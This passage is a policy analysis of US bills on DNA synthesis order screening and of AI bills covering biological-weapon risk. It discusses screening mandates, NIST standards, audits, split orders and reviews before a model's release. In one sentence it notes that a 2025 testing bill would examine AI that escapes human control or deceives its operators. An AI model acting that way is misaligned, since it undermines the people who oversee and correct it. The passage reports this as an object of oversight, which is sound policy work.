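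Earlier passage might have helped. If Congress had enacted H.R. 9194 at the end of 2024 and NIST had convened the consortium the following March, the report would have been due in September 2026, only a few weeks before that deadline. The research could have produced usable tests before the report was due.

### The provider that does not screen

The same one-page summary says that "inconsistent adoption" of screening has created vulnerabilities. Some of that inconsistency comes from uncertainty about what good screening involves, or from the cost of investigating false alarms, and better standards could reduce both. But a company may also skip screening to save money and win business, and H.R. 3029 would change nothing for such a company.

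Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, makes this objection in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He writes that screening is expensive, delays some orders, and occasionally means refusing a sale. He believes that as long as compliance is optional, some company will eventually put revenue first, and that one provider's failure can undo the work of all the others.

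A more demanding voluntary standard could widen the cost gap between companies that follow it and careless competitors, because the companies that follow it would pay for better software and more expert review. It could also narrow the gap, because a more accurate test produces fewer false alarms and so takes up less staff time. Which effect is larger depends on the tests NIST develops, so nobody can know yet.

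Support for binding rules was well established before the House voted. In November 2025 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which brings together researchers from industry, academia and government, recommended an enforceable framework in its advice on Trump's biological research order (EBRC, 2025). It based this recommendation largely on its contacts with providers, customers and standards bodies. Gammack also signed the open letter for mandatory screening published in June 2026, less than seven weeks before the House vote.

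Advocates of a mandate could still support H.R. 3029. Gammack argues that participation in screening must become mandatory and that the technology must improve. He wants screening to predict what a sequence does instead of only matching it against known pathogens, and to catch dangerous designs that a buyer has split into harmless-looking pieces. He also wants objective standards for judging customers, because companies now rely partly on subjective judgment. NIST's research could contribute to all of these improvements. The Washington Examiner's 2026 commentary *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* lists H.R. 3029 alongside bills that would make screening mandatory.

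Voluntary standards can also put some pressure on reluctant companies through their customers. Babin told the House that NIST would develop ways for providers to demonstrate that their systems work. A university, drug company or insurer could then insist on suppliers that had done so, even where no federal rule applied. This would probably improve weak screening at firms that sell to large institutions. H.R. 3029 would do little about suppliers that do not screen at all and whose customers prefer not to answer questions, where the danger is greatest.

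Hopkins identifies another risk in screening policy generally, regulatory capture, in which the industry could gain too much influence over its own rules. This risk is relevant to the consortium in H.R. 3029, whose members include the companies and must agree on best practices by consensus. Excluding the companies would be foolish, because they know best how many false alarms a given threshold produces. But a consensus process also lets them resist a standard that costs too much, and the bill does not specify how NIST should proceed if the members cannot agree.

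### What the bill would add to NIST's existing work

NIST has already begun work on this subject without waiting for Congress. *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a list compiled by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, includes a February 2024 announcement that NIST and a nonprofit research consortium would develop safety tools for synthetic biology to guard against misuse of AI. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes an existing agency project on the subject. *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset*, a notice from the contractor Signature Science, reports that researchers have compared several screening programs on a NIST test dataset, which is the kind of measurement research that H.R. 3029 would order.

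NSTM-6, the White House policy of November 2026, gave NIST a larger role than H.R. 3029 does by requiring the agency to verify screening tools itself. The bill calls for best practices in conformity assessment but does not require NIST to assess anyone. If a future president withdrew the policy, the bill would preserve the research and the consortium, but the system of verified screeners could disappear.

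The bill's authorization of $5 million a year would also give NIST's supporters a figure to cite when Congress divides up the budget. But the House settled on that amount for a research program, months before the White House gave NIST the job of verifying screeners and suppliers.

If the bill became law in December 2026 and the consortium first met in March 2027, its report would be due in September 2028. NSTM-6 comes into full force in October 2027, so NIST will have to set its standards before it receives the consortium's formal findings. The report could still inform later revisions, and it would go to Congress, which has no other guaranteed source of information on whether screening works.

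The Senate could update H.R. 3029 by giving NIST permanent authority to verify screeners. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to grant that authority and include tests against AI-designed sequences, but through a bill that also binds every supplier. If the Senate amended H.R. 3029, the House would have to vote on it again, and at the start of December the 119th Congress had about a month left.

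## The 2026 bills to make DNA order screening mandatory

H.R. 3029 would leave compliance with NIST's standards voluntary. Two other bills, both from 2026, would require providers to screen orders. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3741 on 29 January, and a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August. Hopkins describes the Senate bill as the first bipartisan one to require screening by the private sector. The 2023 bill to mandate screening had only Democratic sponsors.

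The Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), never mentions AI. It comes closest in a finding that gene synthesis and "the ability to design novel nucleic acid sequences" are becoming more accessible, which may help bad actors develop new pathogens. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), doesn't mention AI either. It quotes Cotton on protecting American biotechnology from bad actors and outdated policies, and Klobuchar on making sure sellers know their customers. The link to AI comes mainly from the bill's supporters, including the AI executives who signed an open letter in June.

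### Who would have to screen

S. 3741 applies to anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to buyers in the United States, and to companies that make or resell synthesis equipment, including benchtop synthesizers. It applies regardless of who funds the customer or where the seller is based, so a foreign company would have to screen the orders it ships to American laboratories.

The definition does not cover an American provider's exports or a company that makes DNA only for its own use. It mentions resellers only in the part about equipment, so it may not cover a dealer that buys finished DNA and resells it. The bill also sets no minimum length for screening, so Commerce would have to choose one. NSTM-6, the White House policy of November 2026, sets the minimum at 50 nucleotides.

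Two figures give a rough idea of how much activity the federal funding rules miss. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports an estimate that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, so the second figure does not show how many would fill a dangerous order. The Institute for Progress, which supports a mandate, cites more direct evidence from several tests, which it says have shown that a determined buyer can get hazardous sequences by choosing providers that screen poorly or not at all.

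### What the Commerce Department would write

The commerce secretary would have one year from enactment to issue regulations, in coordination with the head of NIST. The secretary would draw up a list of sequences of concern after consulting other agencies, companies and researchers, and providers would have to screen orders against that list. Their screening procedures would have to prioritize sequences that could create a pathogen with pandemic potential.

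The bill calls for regular updates to the list, including a fast procedure for adding sequences provisionally, which could use software that scans the scientific literature. Anyone could suggest additions through a docket that protects privacy, and the update system would need strong confidentiality rules. These protections partly address D'Souza's objection to the 2023 Senate bill, that a federal database might make dangerous genetic information easier to find.

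Providers would also have to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. To keep costs down, they could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and the regulations would exempt products that are "clearly non-hazardous" from customer checks. Those products would still need sequence screening, which makes sense because a provider usually has to screen a sequence to know that it is harmless.

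The faster review carries some risk because a trusted institution can employ an untrustworthy person. Mint notes that investigators identified the perpetrator of the 2001 anthrax attacks as a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's biodefense laboratory. Commerce could limit the risk by speeding up the check on the institution but still asking about the individual and the purpose when an order contains a sequence of concern.

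The bill does not explicitly require providers to keep records or report suspicious orders to the authorities, both of which NSTM-6 requires of its certified suppliers. Commerce could probably require records anyway, because auditors would need them to check whether a provider had screened its orders properly, but the text offers less support for a reporting requirement.

Commerce would have to review the regulations at least every two years. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked for a similar statute that made the duty permanent and let officials update the technical details. But S. 3741 authorizes no money and, unlike the 2023 mandate bill, does not provide for industry fees. Without an appropriation, Commerce would have to build a national inspection system from its existing budget.

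### Audits and penalties

The bill provides for a conformity assessment system with two main parts. Auditors would check whether providers had properly screened their orders and customers, and testers would try at random intervals to get prohibited orders through. A provider that failed would have a grace period to correct the problem before losing its conformity status.

The attorney general could sue a provider that broke the screening or customer verification rules. A court could order the provider to stop or award "statutory damages" of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against an organization, with both limits rising with inflation. The bill does not specify whether the limit applies to each improper order or to a provider's conduct as a whole. If one award covered everything, a large provider that fills thousands of orders could treat it as a manageable cost. The European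 Union's proposed biotechnology law, by comparison, would allow penalties of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, according to Hopkins.

Two cross-references in this part of the bill are wrong. The grace-period clause cites the wrong subparagraph for the tests that a provider might fail, and the enforcement section cites a grace period in subsection (a)(5)(C), which does not exist. A committee could quickly correct both errors, but neither bill has reached a markup.

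S. 3741 would also require anyone who receives federal funds to buy only from compliant providers. The damages would not apply to buyers who break this rule. The rule would still give providers a commercial reason to comply, since those that did not could lose their federally funded customers.

### A privately funded order before and after

Suppose a start-up with only private investors orders a gene of 1,500 nucleotides. Under the law in December 2026, the provider can make and ship it without comparing its sequence with any database or asking what the start-up does. NSTM-6 does not prevent this, because the start-up has no federal life sciences funding. The provider would break federal law only in special cases, such as sending a select agent to an unauthorized buyer.

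Once the regulations under S. 3741 took effect, the provider would have to compare the gene with the federal list. If it found no match and the product was clearly non-hazardous, it could skip the customer check, and the start-up might notice only a slightly higher price.

After a match, the provider would have to establish who had placed the order and whether they were legitimate. It would also need a way to send information about the order to a system that looks for suspicious orders across companies. The start-up would probably wait longer than a university with an established record. If the result was still ambiguous, the provider could ask Commerce for help. The regulations would have to settle when a provider must refuse an order, because the bill does not.

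If the provider ignored the rules, an audit or a test order could reveal the violation. The attorney general could then seek an injunction or damages, apparently without waiting for the grace period to end. The start-up would probably not be liable, even if it had lied about its purpose. The enforcement section covers false information, but the requirements it enforces apply only to providers.

The law would be harder to enforce against an overseas provider. The provider would have the same legal duty when it sold to the start-up, but the attorney general might struggle to collect damages from a company with no American assets, and the bill does not require customs officers to stop unscreened shipments. Most foreign companies would still have a strong reason to comply, because they could otherwise lose American buyers, who make around 30% to 40% of worldwide synthetic DNA purchases by Hopkins's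 estimate. That incentive would be weakest for a small supplier with few American customers.

### NIST's tasks and the 90-day review

NIST would support the regulations with technical standards and tests of screening methods. It would also evaluate proposed additions to the list, write guidelines for deciding whether a novel sequence is dangerous, and develop prototype models that predict what a sequence does. Separately, it would have a year to set up a "biotechnology governance sandbox", where agencies, companies and outside experts could test biosecurity tools and ways of governing biotechnology.

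The bill's findings describe screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader strategy. OSTP, the White House science office, would have 90 days to assess federal oversight of biosecurity and biosafety and write a plan to improve it. The assessment would have to cover every federal authority and program in the field and identify overlaps and gaps, and OSTP would have to consult industry and universities. OSTP would have another 90 days to report to Congress, including on whether a new agency is needed, and to start carrying out the parts of the plan that existing law allows.

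Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) focus on this review in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, a commentary for the Federation of American Scientists. They argue that the government has addressed biosecurity problems one at a time for half a century and has rarely checked whether its fixes work. They call 90 days ambitious for a review involving so many agencies but think the urgency justifies it, and they want outside experts to prepare options before the bill passes.

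The deadlines do not fit together well, however. OSTP would have to consider how to consolidate existing rules with the new screening regulations, which might not exist for another nine months. It would also have to consider governance ideas from the sandbox, which NIST might not have opened yet. A first assessment could still map who is responsible for what, but advice on merging the screening rules with other programs would be more useful after Commerce had written those rules. OSTP also replaced the screening framework 15 months late, so Congress could reasonably doubt that it would finish this larger task in three months.

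### The House bill

H.R. 10197 was introduced seven months after the Senate bill and has a different official title, so it is not a simple companion bill. One of its lead sponsors is August Pfluger, the Texas Republican who signed the 2024 letter on screening. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists the bill as bipartisan and records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

| | S. 3741 | H.R. 10197 |
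|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 29 January 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Lead sponsors | Cotton (R), Klobuchar (D) | Bipartisan, including Pfluger (R) |
| Purpose in the official title | Have the commerce secretary issue regulations on nucleic acid synthesis security | Improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce" |
| Committee | Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | House Energy and Commerce |

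The Senate bill covers only sales to buyers in the United States. The House bill's title refers to foreign commerce, but that alone does not establish that the bill would cover exports, because "interstate and foreign commerce" is a standard phrase for the trade that Congress has the power to regulate. Whether the bill covers exports could matter to American companies that ship DNA abroad.

According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025), the committee's oversight subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology on 17 December 2025. The chairman, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and a physician, praised AI's promise for patients and said the government must keep assessing whether its safeguards and reporting systems were adequate. That month, Pannu also testified to an Energy and Commerce subcommittee and recommended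 a gene synthesis law. The hearing and Pannu's testimony came before either bill existed and gave the sponsors of H.R. 10197 a committee record to build on.

### The open letter of June 2026

Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organized the 4 June 2026 letter supporting mandatory screening. Fortune (2026) describes the first as conservative-leaning and the second as nonpartisan. Press coverage focused on three signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The list of signatories published by FAI also includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer.

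The signatories included people from DNA makers that would have to do the screening, among them Emily Leproust, who runs Twist Bioscience, Jason Gammack of Ansa Biotechnologies, and the chief technology officer of ATUM. James Diggans, a Twist vice president who chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, also signed. Other signatories included David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Gerald Parker, a former head of biosecurity at the White House National Security Council.

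The letter's signatories asked Congress to require screening of DNA and RNA orders and of the equipment for making DNA and RNA. Providers would check orders for sequences of concern and verify customers before shipping. They would also record orders and sequence data so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed. The signatories wanted these records to include sequences that would not look dangerous by themselves. They praised the "legislative efforts currently underway" without naming a bill. S. 3741 does not fully meet their request because it does not expressly require records.

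The letter says that AI systems now outperform expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but it calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and the erosion of barriers to biological weapons a real possibility. Some of the coverage was less careful. Mint, for example, reported that the executives had cited evidence that AI is eroding those barriers. The letter also states that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, which helped bring in people who disagree about AI's dangers, such as Sayash Kapoor, a coauthor of *AI Snake Oil*.

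The AI companies could easily support this law because the costs of screening would fall on DNA providers and their customers. Mint instead interprets the alliance as a sign that none of the companies expected to lose ground to competitors. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that the duties in NSTM-6 do not necessarily apply to developers of AI models or design tools. The AI executives' support is therefore weak evidence that they are willing to accept regulation, although Anthropic proposed testing duties for leading developers, including itself, in the same month. The DNA executives' signatures are stronger evidence that their industry considers a mandate workable, since their companies would have to comply with it.

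Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", according to Mint. The letter asked Congress to act during its current session. It also encouraged states to consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines to keep the rules consistent. Legislators in New York and California had already introduced such bills. In his article in The Scientist, Gammack supports S. 3741 and credits California for acting, but warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. S. 3741 would replace earlier voluntary federal guidance, but it has no clause overriding state law, so it would not necessarily prevent such a patchwork.

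### Lists and AI-designed sequences

S. 3741 ties a provider's duty to a list of sequences, but AI can help redesign a protein so that its sequence no longer resembles a known threat. Hopkins warns that policies focused on lists may therefore quickly become obsolete.

Supporters can answer that a list can be updated and that screening can catch more than exact matches. Commerce could add sequences quickly and would have to revisit its rules every two years. Screening software can flag close relatives of a listed sequence, and its makers have already updated it once to catch AI-redesigned proteins. NIST's guidelines for novel sequences and its research on predicting what a sequence does could extend the protection.

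The research is only weakly connected to the duty to screen, because NIST would have no deadline for its prediction models and Commerce would not have to make providers use them. But requiring such models immediately could be worse. Hopkins cautions that without validated ways to measure screening tools, mandates could become compliance exercises with little security value, and adds that reliable methods are now emerging. Congress could address both concerns by requiring Commerce to adopt function-based screening once NIST has shown that it works.

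### Split orders and benchtop machines

A buyer can split an order for one design among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. S. 3741 requires providers' screening procedures to include a way to send information about potential sequences of concern to a shared mechanism that would detect split orders. The secretary or an independent organization "may" maintain the mechanism.

The word "may" probably concerns only who runs the system, because the same sentence requires providers to be able to send it information. Critics can still read it as making the whole system optional, and the bill does not order anyone to build it, so a department with little money could delay. Changing "may" to "shall" would remove the doubt.

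The bill's wording could miss split orders, because providers would send information only about orders for *potential* sequences of concern, and the separate parts of a split order may look harmless. Commerce could define that term broadly, but then the system would collect many more designs that customers expect providers to keep secret. The bill offers some protection by exempting customer information in these submissions from public records requests. The open letter's proposal that each provider keep its own records would be less intrusive and would help investigators afterward, but it would not stop an order in time.

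The bill's wording is also unclear on benchtop synthesizers. Its sequence screening rule applies to equipment makers as well as DNA sellers, and a manufacturer could hardly screen sequences except through controls in the machine or a connected service. Commerce could therefore require machines to refuse unauthorized jobs, as NSTM-6 does. But the bill does not oblige Commerce to do this, and manufacturers could challenge such a rule as going beyond what Congress wrote. The bill can also be read as requiring the seller to check only the buyer at the time of sale, after which the owner could make anything. It is also unclear how the bill would apply to machines already in laboratories.

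### Cost and market power

Providers must pay for software, expert review and audits even when screening finds nothing, and a small provider has fewer sales over which to spread those costs. An award of $750,000 that a large company could absorb might put a small one out of business.

*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, replies that inexpensive tools have already helped screening spread. It lists three free, open-source tools (the Common Mechanism, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano) and notes that companies can also buy commercial products. The paper draws on interviews with companies and scientists who had spoken in favor of legislation, so it may underestimate the burden on firms that have never screened. Companies would still have to pay staff to investigate matches and question customers, but the free tools weaken the claim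 that a small company would have to build an expensive system of its own.

Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a malicious buyer would then know where to order. The bill's technical assistance and its exemption for harmless products are safer ways to help small companies. Congress could also subsidize expert review for them.

A related concern is that a mandate would protect the largest companies from competition. The bill's endorsers include Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, which have an interest in making their rivals pay for screening too. Hopkins acknowledges that larger firms have more capacity to comply and stand to benefit. As a remedy, the article proposes a competitive market in outside screening services, with clear public NIST standards, so that a new provider could buy screening instead of developing its own.

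A mandate would stop careless competitors from undercutting the companies, so their argument can be sound even though it is self-interested. A mandate could also give large companies an unfair advantage, depending on the audit and paperwork requirements, which S. 3741 leaves to the Commerce Department. Small providers and their customers would need meaningful input into that rulemaking.

### Opposition, status and the proposed merger

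By early December 2026, no industry group or member of Congress had publicly opposed either bill. The clearest hostile commentary is a Substack newsletter post, *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens* (Fleetwood, 2026), which presents S. 3741 as permanent federal control over the genetic material for both pathogens and vaccines. The post is right that the bill replaces voluntary guidance with penalties and gives officials broad power over the list. But calling this control of the material itself is an exaggeration, because the bill regulates sales and would let legitimate customers keep ordering. A badly judged addition to the list could still delay vaccine work during an outbreak, so Commerce has good reason to set a time limit on provisional listings.

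The bills moved slowly despite the lack of organized opposition. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) science policy tracker's entry, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists one Democratic cosponsor and no action except the bill's introduction on 29 January. The summer newsletter of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026) listed no House counterpart for S. 3741, though three of the four other bills it listed had one. H.R. 10197 was introduced later, with about four months of the Congress left. Neither bill had a hearing, markup or vote on record by early December. Both will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first, alone or as part of a larger measure such as the annual defense bill.

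S. 3741 is before the same Senate committee as H.R. 3029, which has already passed the House. The committee could combine S. 3741's duty to screen with H.R. 3029's consortium and authorization of $5 million a year, which would give the mandate some of the technical support it lacks. But the combined bill would regulate a whole industry, and H.R. 3029 passed because it didn't regulate anyone.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors and committee leaders to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the 120th Congress. The merged bill would keep the Senate bill's basic design, with binding rules from Commerce within a year of enactment and a review every two years. It would extend the screening duty to every provider, reseller and benchtop synthesizer manufacturer, and to sales to both foreign and American customers. It would also authorize NIST to test and verify the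 screening tools that providers use, including with AI-designed sequences.

The merged bill could give the two chambers one text to work on, but its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and persuade new committees to take it up. If it became law in March 2027, Commerce would have until March 2028 to issue the regulations. By then, NSTM-6 would have been in full force for five months, and providers with only private customers could still be shipping orders without screening them.

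## General AI bills that name biological weapons among the risks

Unlike the DNA screening bills, which regulate DNA orders, other bills would have the government or outside experts examine AI models, usually for several dangers including biological weapons. They range from a 2024 bill that would have let the Commerce Department block a model's release to a 2026 bill that would offer developers voluntary tests. The latest proposals for a national AI law also include duties on biological risk, but their sponsors have tied those duties to limits on state regulation.

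### A power to block a model's release

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, cosponsored the 2023 pandemic preparedness bill that contained an AI study. On 19 December 2024 he introduced a much stronger bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. Their announcement, the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, says the bill deals "exclusively" with extreme national security risks from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

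The bill would have covered models available to users in the United States and trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only very large models reach. A covered model also had to be either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, nuclear and radioactive materials, or cyber capabilities.

Despite its reference to biology, S. 5616 probably would have covered few biological design tools, because specialized tools usually take far less computing power to train than leading chatbots. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, one-thousandth of its general threshold. The bill would have required the commerce secretary to recommend any needed changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could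 have adopted them.

A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have had a year to design an evaluation. Its staff would have had to include biotechnology experts. Before releasing a covered model, the developer would have run the evaluation and sent the office the results. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited the release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks. The developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the commerce secretary.

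In effect, the evaluation would have measured uplift. The office would first have set a baseline for how able a person is to create a biological or other threat without a covered model, then the evaluation would have assessed whether the model's outputs raised the risk above that baseline. The office could hardly have required a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues for every release. It would probably have relied on written tests and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. These methods measure a model's knowledge better than they measure what a novice could do with it in a laboratory.

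The baseline also excluded every covered model, including those already on the market. The office would therefore have compared a new model with a world without frontier AI, and could have blocked it even if it added nothing to what competitors already offered. That is a defensible way to judge total danger, but competitors' models would have stayed available unless the office had also reviewed them.

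S. 5616 does not define a biological risk or expressly require a developer to wait for the review before releasing a model, although the commerce secretary could have set timelines by regulation. The bill would have barred the office from requiring developers to test for anything beyond the five listed kinds of risk in the evaluation, so a later administration could not have used the evaluation to police political bias or job losses.

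Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to 10 years in prison, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill authorized $50 million for the office. It would also have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to verify their foreign customers, much as the screening bills would require DNA providers to verify theirs.

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called S. 5616 the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of the most advanced AI. The sponsors introduced it 15 days before the 118th Congress ended, and Romney was retiring. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists the bill's introduction as the only action. Because Congress had so little time to consider the bill, its failure is very weak evidence of how much support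 it had.

### A mandatory testing bill that leaves biology out

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill would make testing mandatory. It does not mention biology, and its closest reference is to "a risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government.

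A terrorist group's use of AI to prepare a biological attack would probably fit that phrase. It is less clear whether a lone novice's use of a chatbot would, since the bill does not define "another adversary". The Energy Department would decide how much of its testing, if any, to devote to biology.

The bill uses the same threshold as Romney's, 10²⁶ operations, and applies it to any AI system. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

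The program would also test for AI that escapes human control or deceives its operators, threats to critical infrastructure, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and labor markets. The testing would be classified, which is appropriate for biology because detailed results could help an attacker. But the department could not reject a model that performed badly, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if the tests had found that it gave useful help with a pathogen.

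Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding and argues that the duty to hand over information, backed by fines, makes it a "de facto regulatory scheme". That description is fair, even though the bill leaves the choice of permanent rules to a later Congress.

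When the sponsors introduced the bill, FedScoop noted that they were also working against the direction of President Trump, who was moving away from Biden's emphasis on AI safety. Legisletter's June 2026 tracker page, *S. 2938*, still lists the referral to the Senate commerce committee as the latest action.

### Voluntary tests with more detail on biology

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) imposes the weakest duties of these three bills but covers biology in the most detail. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on 26 February 2026 with Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. Hickenlooper also led the 2023 bill to update the voluntary guidance on DNA screening.

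The bill would write NIST's AI testing center, CAISI, into law. The center's functions would include examining safeguards against "unintended use" of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and energy-security threats. "Unintended" presumably refers to the developer's intentions, since an attacker would use the model deliberately.

NIST and the Energy Department would also have a year to start a program of testbeds, which are facilities for running repeatable tests on AI systems. The agencies would have to give priority to finding security vulnerabilities, including those involving biological threats, and could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. They would have to consider whether their tests apply to systems trained mainly on biological sequence data that could help create "a pandemic or biological weapon".

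That last provision describes biological design tools, which the other two bills would mostly not cover. Because S. 3952 has no computing threshold, it could cover small tools as well as large ones. But the agencies only have to "take under consideration" whether their tests apply, so they could comply without testing any design tools.

Participation would be voluntary. The center would work from public information and whatever companies chose to provide, and the bill gives NIST no new enforcement power. Only the center and the company could see material the company marked as confidential, but other agencies could receive aggregated information with identifying details removed. These terms might persuade more developers to take part. They could also make it harder for CAISI to warn ASPR or the FBI about a specific model, the situation in which a finding about biological risk would be most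 useful.

An earlier version, S. 4178, advanced further than either mandatory bill. The Senate commerce committee voted on 31 July 2024 to report it with amendments, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), but it expired when that Congress ended. S. 3952 went to the same committee. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service cited S. 3952's provision on biological and other threats as an example of what Congress could still consider.

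### Biological risk in the proposals for a national AI law

In 2026, the White House and several members of Congress proposed national AI laws that would preempt, or override, state laws. The White House published its recommendations on 20 March. FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* lists six topics: children, communities and small businesses, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, and preemption. Biological weapons are not among them. The recommendations would also bar states from regulating AI development, according to the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).

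Blackburn had released her own draft two days earlier, and published accounts differ on how much state law it would override. The National Law Review says it would override state laws on how frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, manage catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* says it would override state law only where that law conflicts with the draft. If the National Law Review is right, the draft could override a state rule about biological weapons even if a company could comply with both laws.

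The House proposals would impose duties on AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who also sponsors the 2026 pandemic preparedness renewal, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans covering risks such as AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and to hire auditors to check compliance every six months. It would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

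In July the two members introduced one part of that draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the causes listed in the definition is assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.

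The definition excludes information available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This could cause disputes in biology, where scientists publish many methods openly. A chatbot may help mainly by explaining a published method or working out why a user's attempt failed. A developer could argue that the information was already public, and a regulator could answer that advice tailored to one person's failed experiment was not.

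The duties increase with the developer's size, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Every developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when releasing it, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A developer that also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. An outside auditor checks its compliance every year.
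- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain a verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how severe the harm is. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that likelihood for biological weapons, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

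The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only the developer's own staff were using it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. Unlike Romney's bill, the act would let developers set their own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department.

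The bill would not cover most biological design tools, because it applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use. The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | S. 3952 (2026) | H.R. 9925 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, general-purpose or built for biology and similar fields | Over 10²⁶ operations | No threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations, general-purpose |
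| Who tests or checks | Developer runs a government test; Commerce may review | Energy Department | NIST and Energy Department | Developer, with outside auditors and verifiers |
| Mandatory | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Power to stop a release | If risks are insufficiently mitigated | Only if the developer fails to cooperate | None | If catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Biology in the text | One of five kinds of risk, undefined | Not mentioned | Biological threats; models trained on biological sequences | Nonpublic help with a biological weapon |

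### State laws and the dispute over preemption

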